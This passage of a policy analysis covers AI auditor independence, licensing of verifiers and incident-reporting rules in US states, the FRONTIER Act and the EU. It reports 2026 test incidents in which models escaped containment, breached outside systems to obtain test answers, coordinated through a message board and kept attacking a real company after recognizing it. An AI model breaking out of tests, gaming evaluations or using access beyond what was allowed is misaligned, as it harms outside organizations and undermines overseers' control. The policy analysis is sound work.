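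Congress didn't change the basic arrangement, though, and public companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favor of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. They also cite a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

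Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit that could revoke accreditation and whose standards would need final government approval. They also propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. They call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. Such a board can catch and punish bad audits, but an auditor who wants to keep a client still has a reason to be lenient in cases the board doesn't review.

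The accounting market also shows the danger of having few auditors. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 cut the number of giant accounting firms from five to four. A regulator that licensed only three AI auditors might hesitate to revoke a license, because doing so would leave some developers without an auditor.

### Regulatory markets and independent verification

In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments would require AI companies to buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators. Officials would decide which harms the public needs protection from, and the regulators would compete to find the best ways to check for them.

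The model has four steps:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum acceptable risk, without prescribing how to measure or achieve it.
2. Private bodies propose their own methods, and the government licenses those whose methods look adequate.
3. Each developer hires one of the licensed bodies, which compete for the work.
4. The government compares each body's judgments with what happens in the field and revokes the licenses of those that approve unsafe systems.

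Fathom, a nonprofit funded by philanthropists that accepts no corporate donations, has promoted this idea under the name independent verification organizations (IVOs). Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes an opt-in version, in which a company that passes earns a trusted signal and some legal clarity. That is a large departure from Clark and Hadfield's proposal. A developer that expects to fail can stay out, so an opt-in scheme will mostly attract the companies that need it least.

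The hardest step is comparing verifiers by their results in the field. Suppose a lenient verifier approves five developers that each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. On average, the first catastrophe would come after 20 years. If a strict verifier held the same five developers to 0.1%, the average would be 200 years. The government can't base licenses on a record that takes decades to form.

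The government could count smaller events instead, such as a model breaking out of a test. If a verifier's clients are expected to average two serious incidents a year, six or more in one year would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, so six would justify an investigation. But this would penalize verifiers whose clients look hard for incidents and report them honestly, so the government would have to check how complete the reports are before using them to compare verifiers.

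Competition among auditors may make verification worse. In Gujarat, auditors competed mainly on price, and many of the most reputable told Duflo and colleagues that they had cut back or closed their audit businesses because accurate reports weren't profitable. Duflo and colleagues also cite a theoretical model of credit ratings in which more competition lowers the quality of information. Competing verifiers may well invent better tests, but if the developer is the customer, they also have a reason to compete on leniency, and only the threat of losing a license discourages this.

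### California and Virginia

California's legislature has repeatedly considered audit requirements. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but the final law does not include that requirement. As of July 1, 2026, California had enacted no independent audit requirement for AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

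SB 813, which Fathom sponsors, would create a seven-member commission by July 2027 to write two tiers of voluntary standards. Auditors would use the minimum tier to check whether an AI system meets state law, and IVOs would use the advanced tier to identify systems that go well beyond its requirements. The commission would also write procedures for suspending auditors who hide conflicts of interest, misstate their findings or keep poor records. The bill itself doesn't say who should choose or pay an auditor.

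The Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 7, and an Assembly committee heard it with amendments on July 1. It takes effect only if a companion bill, AB 1405, also becomes law. AB 1405's author planned to turn it into a bill creating a registry of AI auditors, and on July 1 it was still waiting in the Senate Appropriations Committee. Anyone relying on the scheme would need to check the final status of both bills.

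The California Chamber of Commerce objects that seven commissioners can't know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI to write good standards for them. According to the analysis, working groups could draft each standard and send it to the commission. This would add expertise but also bring back some of the delay that a small commission is supposed to avoid.

Virginia decided to study the idea first. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, a 2026 law, required the legislature's technology commission to evaluate a framework for IVOs that check AI systems against best practices for preventing injury and property damage. The commission had to consider whether measurable indicators of risk exist, what standards already apply, how other states assess AI and what a framework would cost. If it favored the idea, it also had to assess whether licensing was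 feasible and whether the state's information technology agency could run it. Its report was due on November 1, 2026. It makes sense to ask about indicators early, because a license means little if nobody can measure whether a verifier's judgments are correct.

### Licensing under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act contains the most detailed licensing scheme. Unlike Fathom's opt-in version, it would make verification compulsory for very large developers.

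An applicant for a license would submit a plan to the new Under Secretary of Commerce. The plan would cover the applicant's tests and methods, how it would keep them current, how it would prescribe fixes, its subcontractors and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary could grant a license only after finding every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.

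Read strictly, that last condition could exclude almost every firm that does verification full-time, since a firm paid only by, say, three developers gets all of its income from the industry. A looser reading would require only that the firm own no shares in its clients. The bill leaves the question to regulations on conflicts of interest and funding.

The U.S. House of Representatives text is more specific about the separate yearly compliance audit of large developers. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's results. But the developer picks the auditor and may replace it after a critical report, so the auditor can still lose future fees because of its findings.

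At least every six months, an IVO would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the IVO would have seven more to judge whether the fixes are adequate. If the IVO determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model. This duty would severely test the IVO's independence, because a referral could cost its own client billions of dollars.

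The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license if it departed seriously from its plan, lost its independence or used obsolete methods. A verifier would also lose its license for approving models that turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This exception is well designed because it makes reporting problems honestly the best way for a verifier to protect its license.

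Other penalties for careless verifiers are weak. The daily fines in the verification section apply to developers. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury, and an IVO that had followed the rules couldn't be guilty of willful misconduct. Few firms would take the work without some protection, because one disaster could bankrupt them. But this immunity means that deterring careless verification depends almost entirely on the Under Secretary's willingness to revoke licenses.

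Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on the number of licensed verifiers, their capacity and their independence. Fathom supports the bill and particularly likes that it licenses competing verifiers and doesn't write a single testing method into law.

### Are there enough auditors?

In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked audit procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complex audits.

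As a rough estimate, the country would need about 90 full-time specialists if each of five developers needed 15 and a second team repeated a fifth of the work. METR's embedded team at Anthropic and Apollo Research's team at OpenAI have six people each. Many of the other people with the right skills work for the developers, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors would shrink the supply further.

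The shortage of auditors justifies phasing in audits but is a poor reason not to require them. Firms won't train auditors if they may never have clients, and the 2028 start date in Illinois gives them a reason to begin. The FRONTIER Act would also let an IVO subcontract parts of its work while remaining responsible for all of it, so a firm with experience of internal controls could hire specialists to test the models.

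Under the federal bill, the shortage could delay the requirement to hire an IVO. Developers would have to hire one within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with room for a client. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, the licensing rules would be due around the end of that year, the first license might come in spring 2028, and developers would need a verifier by spring 2029. If no applicant qualified, the requirement would never take effect. But a single license would start the one-year period for every very large developer, even if the new verifier could take on only one of them.

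### The supervising office and the November revision

Licensing also requires a capable licensor. The July text creates the Under Secretary in one line of its definitions and lets the Secretary of Commerce fill the post without the Senate confirmation that other Commerce under secretaries need. It authorizes no budget for the office and no special power to hire technical experts, and it limits registration fees to the cost of registration. The June draft would have given its licensing body, CAISI, $100 million a year for three years and the power to pay experts more than ordinary federal salaries. Under the July text, the rules on safety frameworks, IVOs and model changes would all have the same 180-day deadline.

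CAISI's recent history suggests how such an office could weaken. Its name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, now fits the administration's vocabulary. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the news agency that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think closer ties to the president could bring the center more money and attention. But in an office that licenses verifiers, such ties would also let political staff influence who gets or loses a license.

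Rep. Lori Trahan's outline of November 19 would change the bill to guarantee evaluators access to developers, have the government assign evaluators, and create a new office in the Commerce Department. Assignment is the most important of these changes because a developer could no longer drop an evaluator for writing a critical report or making a 72-hour referral. Guaranteed access would help assigned evaluators, since a developer may be less helpful to an evaluator it didn't choose.

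Assignment also gives the supervising office more power. When developers choose their verifiers, a weak office might license lenient ones, but a careful developer could still hire a strict one. If the office assigns verifiers, political direction could lead it to send a lenient one to a favored company and a harsh one to a critic of the administration. A public lottery among qualified verifiers would prevent most of this and cost almost nothing to run.

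### Four ways to choose and pay

Who chooses the auditor and who pays are separate decisions. In its June 2026 policy proposals, Anthropic suggested that governments could fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding, while developers would still engage them. In the Gujarat trial, companies neither chose nor paid their auditors.

| Design | Where used or proposed | Auditor's reason to please the company | Main difficulty with few developers |
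|---|---|---|---|
| Company chooses and pays | White House Accord; Illinois | Strong: the company controls both the fee and the renewal | Two companies can buy audits of very different quality |
| Company chooses a licensed auditor and pays; a public body supervises | US financial auditing; FRONTIER Act's July text for IVOs | Weaker: the auditor can lose its license, but the client still controls renewal | The supervisor may not dare to revoke one of only three or four licenses |
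| Company chooses; a common pool pays | Close to Anthropic's June proposals | Weaker: the company can't cut the fee, but it can still pick a lenient auditor | Someone must set fees for very different audits |
| Government assigns; a common pool pays; a second team rechecks | Gujarat trial; the November outline includes assignment | Weakest: the company controls neither the fee nor the renewal | Few eligible auditors, more people with access to secrets, and a risk of political assignment |

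The best target for frontier developers is a system in which auditors are assigned to them and paid from a shared pool. If five developers each needed a $5 million audit and rechecks added a fifth to the cost, the pool would need $30 million a year. That is three times the federal center's budget, so the money should come from a levy on developers. An equal split would cost Alder $6 million a year, or 0.03% of its revenue.

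Assigned auditors could start on contracts of about three years, to give each team time to learn how a company works. A developer could reject a candidate for a documented conflict of interest, but not for its past findings. Three-year limits weren't enough by themselves in Gujarat, so fixed terms should come with rechecks.

Rechecks could also start before Congress settles who assigns the auditors. The FRONTIER Act's July text already lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. A regulation could require the office to order some of these assessments at random, so verifiers would know that a second team might repeat any of their work.

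## Which incidents must be reported, how fast and to whom

Audits are often a year apart. In between, authorities learn of a serious failure only if the company, a victim or a journalist tells them. A reporting rule obliges the company to tell them. The rule's drafters must decide what counts as an incident, how long the company has to report it and from what moment, who receives the report, what the first and final reports contain, and who else may read them. In 2026, models from four leading developers broke into outsiders' systems during tests, and no AI law in the United States required the break-ins to be reported.

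### The 2026 test incidents

The incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, in which a model attacks practice targets with some of its safeguards off so that its developer can measure how well it hacks.

OpenAI's case became public first. On July 16, Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, disclosed that an automated attacker had breached its systems, taking more than 17,000 actions within hours, according to KQED, a California public broadcaster. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) identified the attacker as a combination of its own models, including one it had never released. OpenAI had been testing them in a closed environment whose only outside connection was a program for installing software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that program, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face's production database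 to get the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI later found that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter one account on each of four other services.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin searching 141,006 of its own test runs on July 23. On July 30 it reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations, with the earliest incidents dating to April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environments, had left an internet connection open. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no connection, so Claude mistook real systems for part of the exercise. In the most serious case, a model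 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It extracted credentials, accessed several hundred rows of live data, and continued after recognizing that the system was real. In another case, Claude published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. By July 30, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

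Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, again after a configuration error, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May during a test that Irregular ran, according to a news report quoted on software developer Willison's weblog (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case on August 4. Its testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

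None of the four developers reported an injury, and that fact decides how most of the definitions apply.

### What counts as an incident

California's SB 53 was the only American frontier law in force in the summer of 2026. It recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
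- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Under this definition, a thief could copy a model's weights and the developer wouldn't have to tell the state unless somebody was hurt. Reports go to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a state hearing on August 10 that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, later blamed the compute threshold for the gap. But the loss-of-control clause would have excluded the event however much computing power OpenAI had used to train the models, because nobody was hurt.

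Only the deception clause might have applied. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that circumvented the controls isolating them from the internet and communicated through unauthorized channels. OpenAI had designed the test to provoke attacks on practice targets, not on its own network. Still, a lawyer could argue that exploiting a software flaw isn't deception, and the state evidently didn't apply the clause.

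New York's and Illinois's definitions closely follow California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so they probably have the same gap. The FRONTIER Act would close part of it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists loss of control and theft of weights as reportable under the bill, with no injury condition. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks arising from their models, including models they use only internally.

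The bill's phrase "loss of control" is vague, though. It plainly fits OpenAI's models, which broke out of a closed environment. Anthropic describes its own three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude was doing its assigned task through a connection left open by mistake. A developer could reason the same way and decide that it never lost control and has nothing to report.

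The European Union has two reporting regimes. Article 73 of the AI Act will cover high-risk systems. The code of practice for general-purpose models covers the most capable models, and the code's list of serious incidents includes cyberattacks and theft of model weights, even if nobody is hurt.

The table applies each definition to the 2026 events.

| Regime | OpenAI's models escape a closed environment | Tests with Irregular: Anthropic, Meta and Google |
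|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Not reportable, according to the state | Not reportable: no death or injury |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Probably not reportable, and neither law was in effect | Probably not reportable |
| FRONTIER Act | Reportable if a model above 10^26 operations took part | Unclear: depends on the meaning of "loss of control" and on each model's training compute |
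| EU Article 73 | Not reportable: these were not high-risk systems on the market | Not reportable |
| EU code of practice | Reportable as a cyberattack, if the AI Act applies to tests | Same for Anthropic and Google; Meta declined to sign the code |

A definition based on what the model did would have covered all of these incidents. It could include any case where a model gains unauthorized access to a system that its developer doesn't control, at any stage of development and whether or not anyone is hurt. It should apply to every general-purpose model of a covered developer, because some of Anthropic's models may fall below the 10^26 threshold.

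Both OpenAI and members of Congress want stronger rules. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after its July disclosure, according to Goryachev's personal blog. In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties, and objected that "misconfigurations" at testing partners are unacceptable when the stakes are so high.

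A broader definition could also cover harms that no frontier law mentions. Critics of SB 53 told CalMatters (2025) that it leaves out discrimination and the systems governments use to score people and deny them services. Article 73 covers breaches of fundamental rights, so a welfare office's AI supplier could have to report a system that wrongly refused people benefits because of their race. A state could add the same category in a separate law on deployers, since emergency officials who watch for catastrophes are poorly suited to judging benefit claims.

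### When the clock starts

The reporting deadline can run from when a company first suspects an incident, becomes aware of one, or should have known about one. Anthropic published enough dates to compare these starting points. On July 23 it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and on July 24 it identified all three incidents.

For the third option, suppose the earliest incident was on April 30 and the law presumes that, after 30 days, a company knows what is in its own test records. The clock would then start on May 30.

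| The clock starts at | Start | 72-hour limit | 5-day limit | 15-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | July 23 | July 26 | July 28 | August 7 |
| Awareness | July 24 | July 27 | July 29 | August 8 |
| Presumed knowledge | May 30 | June 2 | June 4 | June 14 |

Counting from awareness instead of suspicion moves each deadline here by one day, while presuming that the company knew moves it by almost two months. Anthropic's delay came mostly from not knowing what had happened. Google's incidents happened in May and became public in September, though Google may have known about them before then.

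California's 15-day reporting period runs from discovery, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), so a company that never reads its test records will never start the clock. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this problem by starting the clock once a developer knew enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. According to the governor's office, the version she signed that December gives developers 72 hours from when they determine that an incident occurred. A company's lawyers could prolong that determination, so the exact wording of the amended statute matters a lot.

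*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report an incident immediately after it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, even if the investigation is unfinished. If someone has died, suspecting a link is enough to require a report.

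Rules that depend on a company suspecting or knowing about an incident don't work if the company doesn't check for incidents. Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts, after the tests had finished. Six of the 141,006 runs it later searched involved a break-in. A company that reviewed a random tenth of those runs would have had a 47% chance of seeing at least one of the six. Reporting rules should therefore also require companies to check the records of high-risk tests, perhaps within a week. This seems practical now, since Anthropic has installed software that detects and blocks attempted escapes as they happen and alerts a person.

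### Deadlines, recipients and contents

The table compares the main reporting duties. New York and Illinois set shorter deadlines than California.

| Regime | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 1, 2026 |
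| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Applies from January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Takes effect January 1, 2027; many of the duties on large developers start in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | None in the sponsor's summary | New Under Secretary of Commerce; state attorneys general who opt in | Bill, not passed |
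| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | Applies from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Voluntary; the legal duty behind it has applied since August 2025 |

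*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, is the source for the code's deadlines and contents. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "without undue delay", and the code sets specific deadlines in days. Because Meta hasn't signed the code, only the Act's general wording applies to it. That would give Meta more room to argue about timing, but no sure way to prove that it reported soon enough.

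A short deadline is valuable when other organizations face the same danger. OpenAI's models escaped through a flaw in a commercial product, so the vendor's other customers were exposed until the vendor issued a fix. But a company that reports within three days will get some things wrong. OpenAI's announcement of July 21 mentioned a "pre-release model". A week later the company said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and added the four other accounts. By late August it attributed the incident primarily to that prototype.

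Companies can report an incident in stages, before they have all the facts. Under the EU code, the first report gives the dates, the harm and victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company can leave out what it doesn't yet know, as long as it records what is missing. It then sends updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident, and any related patterns in the company's monitoring data. Article 73 also allows an incomplete first report.

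California requires much less. CounselStack, which reproduces the statute, lists four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. A developer can write that in an hour, which suits an emergency, but the list leaves out the cause and the fix, so a regulator would have to ask why, for example, Claude believed it was in a simulation. A good compromise would be to require California's four items and the names of the model and any outside victims within 72 hours, followed by the EU's final report.

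Someone must also notify the victims. Anthropic notified the three affected organizations on July 27, three days after identifying the incidents, but as of July 30 it was still trying to reach one of them. An agency with emergency contacts might have reached that organization sooner. In its first report, a company should therefore list the victims it has reached and ask the agency for help contacting the rest.

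Someone other than the developer may notice an incident. Hugging Face detected the OpenAI attack on its own systems, and the UK institute found its case in its own test. California lets members of the public submit reports, so a victim or testing firm could tell the state directly, but only the developer has a duty to report. Extending that duty to testing firms that run models with reduced safeguards would close this gap, because a firm such as Irregular can see the network records of several developers' tests. To avoid duplicate reports, the tester could send the same message to the developer and the agency.

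### Who may read the reports

California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services can share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the public can't obtain them through a records request. The details of the OpenAI attack became public because OpenAI and a group of outside investigators published them.

Some secrecy is justified because a report might describe a flaw that the vendor hasn't fixed yet, or identify a victim whose systems are still vulnerable. Companies will also write more frankly if a report can't be used as a confession, and the European Commission has stated that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. These reasons are temporary, so a law could keep the full report confidential and require a public summary once the flaw is fixed, or after 90 days if it isn't. The agency would need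 the power to extend the delay for a flaw that remains dangerous.

### Article 73 and its unfinished guidance

Article 73's reporting duty isn't yet in effect, although some copies of the Act still give August 2, 2026 as its starting date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final version of the Digital Omnibus amendments, confirmed that the rules defining high-risk systems will start later, on December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law. The amendments don't change Article 73's own date, but the article can't bind anyone until those rules apply. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same two dates for the reporting duty.

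The guidance on Article 73 is also unfinished. The Act required the Commission to issue it by August 2, 2025. The Commission published a draft on September 26, 2025, and took comments until November 7 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but a Latvijas Banka page that reflects the July 2026 amendments still lists the guidance as a draft. Companies can use the draft to prepare, but its definitions and form are likely to change.

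The amendments also exempt high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design does not change.

Suppose Cedar, the invented hospital group, is privately owned and has a hospital in the EU, where it starts to use a new triage assistant in January 2028. The assistant ranks a patient with a heart attack as non-urgent, and the patient dies. The vendor must report as soon as it suspects a link between the assistant and the death, and no later than 10 days after the vendor or, where applicable, Cedar becomes aware of the incident. If Cedar's staff take eight days to tell the vendor, the vendor could have only two days left, so its contract with Cedar should require notice within a day. If the vendor had put the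 same assistant on the market in November 2027 and never changed its design, it would have no duty to report under Article 73.

If the assistant is also a regulated medical device, the vendor would report the death under the rules for devices, and Article 73 would require a report only for a breach of fundamental rights. The vendor's classification of the product therefore determines which regulator learns of the death.

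### The European inquiries and the research exemption

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their incidents before the public knew. A Commission official confirmed this on July 31 without saying when each company had done so, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The timing matters under the code because five days from Anthropic's discovery would have ended on July 29.

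The Commission began taking more formal steps on October 9, when Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, convened the AI Act's scientific panel. According to Punto Informatico's Italian news report *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the AI Office followed the panel's advice and sent Anthropic and OpenAI requests for information about safety, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Neither report mentions a formal inquiry into Meta or Google.

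The companies have a serious legal defense because the Act exempts research and testing before release, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers everything a model does during such a test. If those lawyers are right, the developer has no duty under the Act to report the escape, however much damage it does. The victims could still rely on ordinary computer crime and data protection law.

A Commission official gave Punto Informatico a narrower reading, saying the Commission won't apply the rules during a test, but the Act applies if the model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as it did with Hugging Face. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

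The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", a phrase the Act uses for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory. Nobody planned these attacks on real companies, so the exclusion does not seem to cover them. But the exemption applies only to work done before a model reaches the market, so it is a stronger defense for OpenAI's unreleased prototype than for any model that customers could already use when it was tested. A court may eventually have to decide whether the exemption applies, in what would be one of the first big disputes over the Act.

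The code helps the Commission somewhat, because its reporting commitments apply throughout a model's life and both companies signed it. But companies sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, so it is doubtful that the code can cover an activity that the Act doesn't. Legislators elsewhere can avoid the dispute by exempting research from licensing and paperwork while stating that any effect on an outsider's systems must be reported.

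### Duplicate reports

Suppose that in 2028 a frontier model escapes from a test and disables a hospital's computers, and a patient is seriously injured. The developer, which operates in all three states and the EU, would have to report to New York and Illinois within 72 hours, to California within 15 days and to the AI Office within five days or less. If the model copied Europeans' personal data, data protection law could require another report within 72 hours. If Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act, the developer would also have to report to the Under Secretary of Commerce. The engineers who understand the incident would spend its first days describing it to five or six offices.

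EU law already removes some of this duplication. If another EU law requires an equivalent report on a system for a listed use, the Article 73 report need only cover breaches of fundamental rights, as is the case for medical devices. Under the 2026 amendments, a provider that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will in most cases report to the AI Office, which must pass the information to the national authority. The code also lets a developer group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest incident.

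The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause covers incident reporting and is meant to let developers report to one recipient instead of several, though state attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports. Letting states see the reports directly makes sense because political pressure could lead a single office to bury one. Under the floor preemption in the November outline, the states' 72-hour deadlines would probably survive if the federal deadline were longer, and developers would still file several reports.

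A common form would help whichever approach Congress chooses. The developer would send the same core facts to every agency that requires a report, and each agency could add a page for its own questions. The OECD published a common reporting framework in February 2025 with 29 items, seven of them mandatory, and the European Commission wants its Article 73 template to align with that work. A field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final would also help. Act legal points out that the EU template for general-purpose models lacks one.

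The form should also carry a single reference number for each event. The OECD's public incident monitor, whose entries are written by AI, has at least two entries on the Meta hack. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) records that no damage occurred. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classifies the changes to the other company's systems as harm to property. Anyone counting entries would therefore count the hack twice, once as harmless and once as harmful.

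### Too many reports

Companies that fear punishment for not reporting may report everything. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, the UK regulator's breach line received about 500 calls a week. In September of that year, James Dipple-Johnstone, then the regulator's deputy commissioner, said about a third of the callers had nothing they needed to report.

AI testing could produce far more false alarms. Suppose a rule required a report whenever software flagged a possible escape, and the software flagged 1% of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs. The regulator would receive about 1,400 reports, of which six would describe real break-ins. At two hours per report, one person would need about a year and a half to read them all.

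Raising the harm threshold would reduce the number of reports but also bring back California's gap. Sorting reports by urgency would be better. A developer would have 72 hours to report any unauthorized access to an outsider's system, any theft of weights and any injury, and 24 hours if lives were at risk. It would group runs with a common cause into one report, so Anthropic's six runs would become three reports. Escapes that never got beyond the developer's own network would go into a quarterly list with a line or two on each. Anthropic's August review found several such cases, in which models had used misconfigurations without compromising anything outside the test environment.

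## Learning from incident reports

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 struck a mountaintop in Virginia on its approach to Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and barely missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

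The AI test incidents of 2026 were somewhat similar. Anthropic's earliest break-in happened in April and Google's in May, and both companies were using the testing firm Irregular. A quick warning to Irregular's other customers might have prevented the break-in in May.

### What happens after a report arrives

Suppose Alder, the fictional leading developer, reports that one of its agents deleted a customer's backups. Staff at the receiving agency first triage the report, deciding how urgent it is by asking whether the agent is still running and whether other customers could soon lose data. Investigators then collect the logs, the exact version of the model and its instructions, and look for the cause. Say they find that a storage tool returned an ambiguous error message and the agent then went ahead with the deletion. Alder rewrites the message and reruns the task several thousand times to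 check the fix. The agency then warns other developers whose agents use the tool, without naming the customer, so that they can learn from the incident too.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports, but does not require it to look for a cause or warn other developers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, identifies triage as one of the design choices the state must make at the start.

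Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared incident reporting in nine US industries. They note that AI researchers still lack agreed ways to classify incidents, investigate them and evaluate fixes. They found that few reporting systems serve both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because people who expect a fine don't volunteer their mistakes. A government that wants to do both probably needs a separate reporting channel for each.

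### Aviation's confidential reports

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognized that its enforcement role would discourage pilots from trusting a reporting program, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. So it asked NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The system opened in April 1976.

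A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within 10 days can avoid a fine or a suspended license, though the FAA may still record the violation. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, this protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, cases that show incompetence, or anyone whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They may telephone the reporter before removing all identifying details and destroying the original. NASA can't order a fix, but it can alert people with the authority to do so. After one such notice, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots had trouble seeing in bad weather.

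ASRS now receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month and has issued over 8,150 alerts in 50 years, about one for every 280 reports. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, allowed for up to 126,000 ASRS reports a year at a cost of about $3 million, or $24 each. Airlines' own safety programs forward about 85% of the reports. The budget doesn't cover a full analysis of every report. When InvestigateWest, a news site, interviewed the system's then director, staff were reading every report but fully processing only a fifth.

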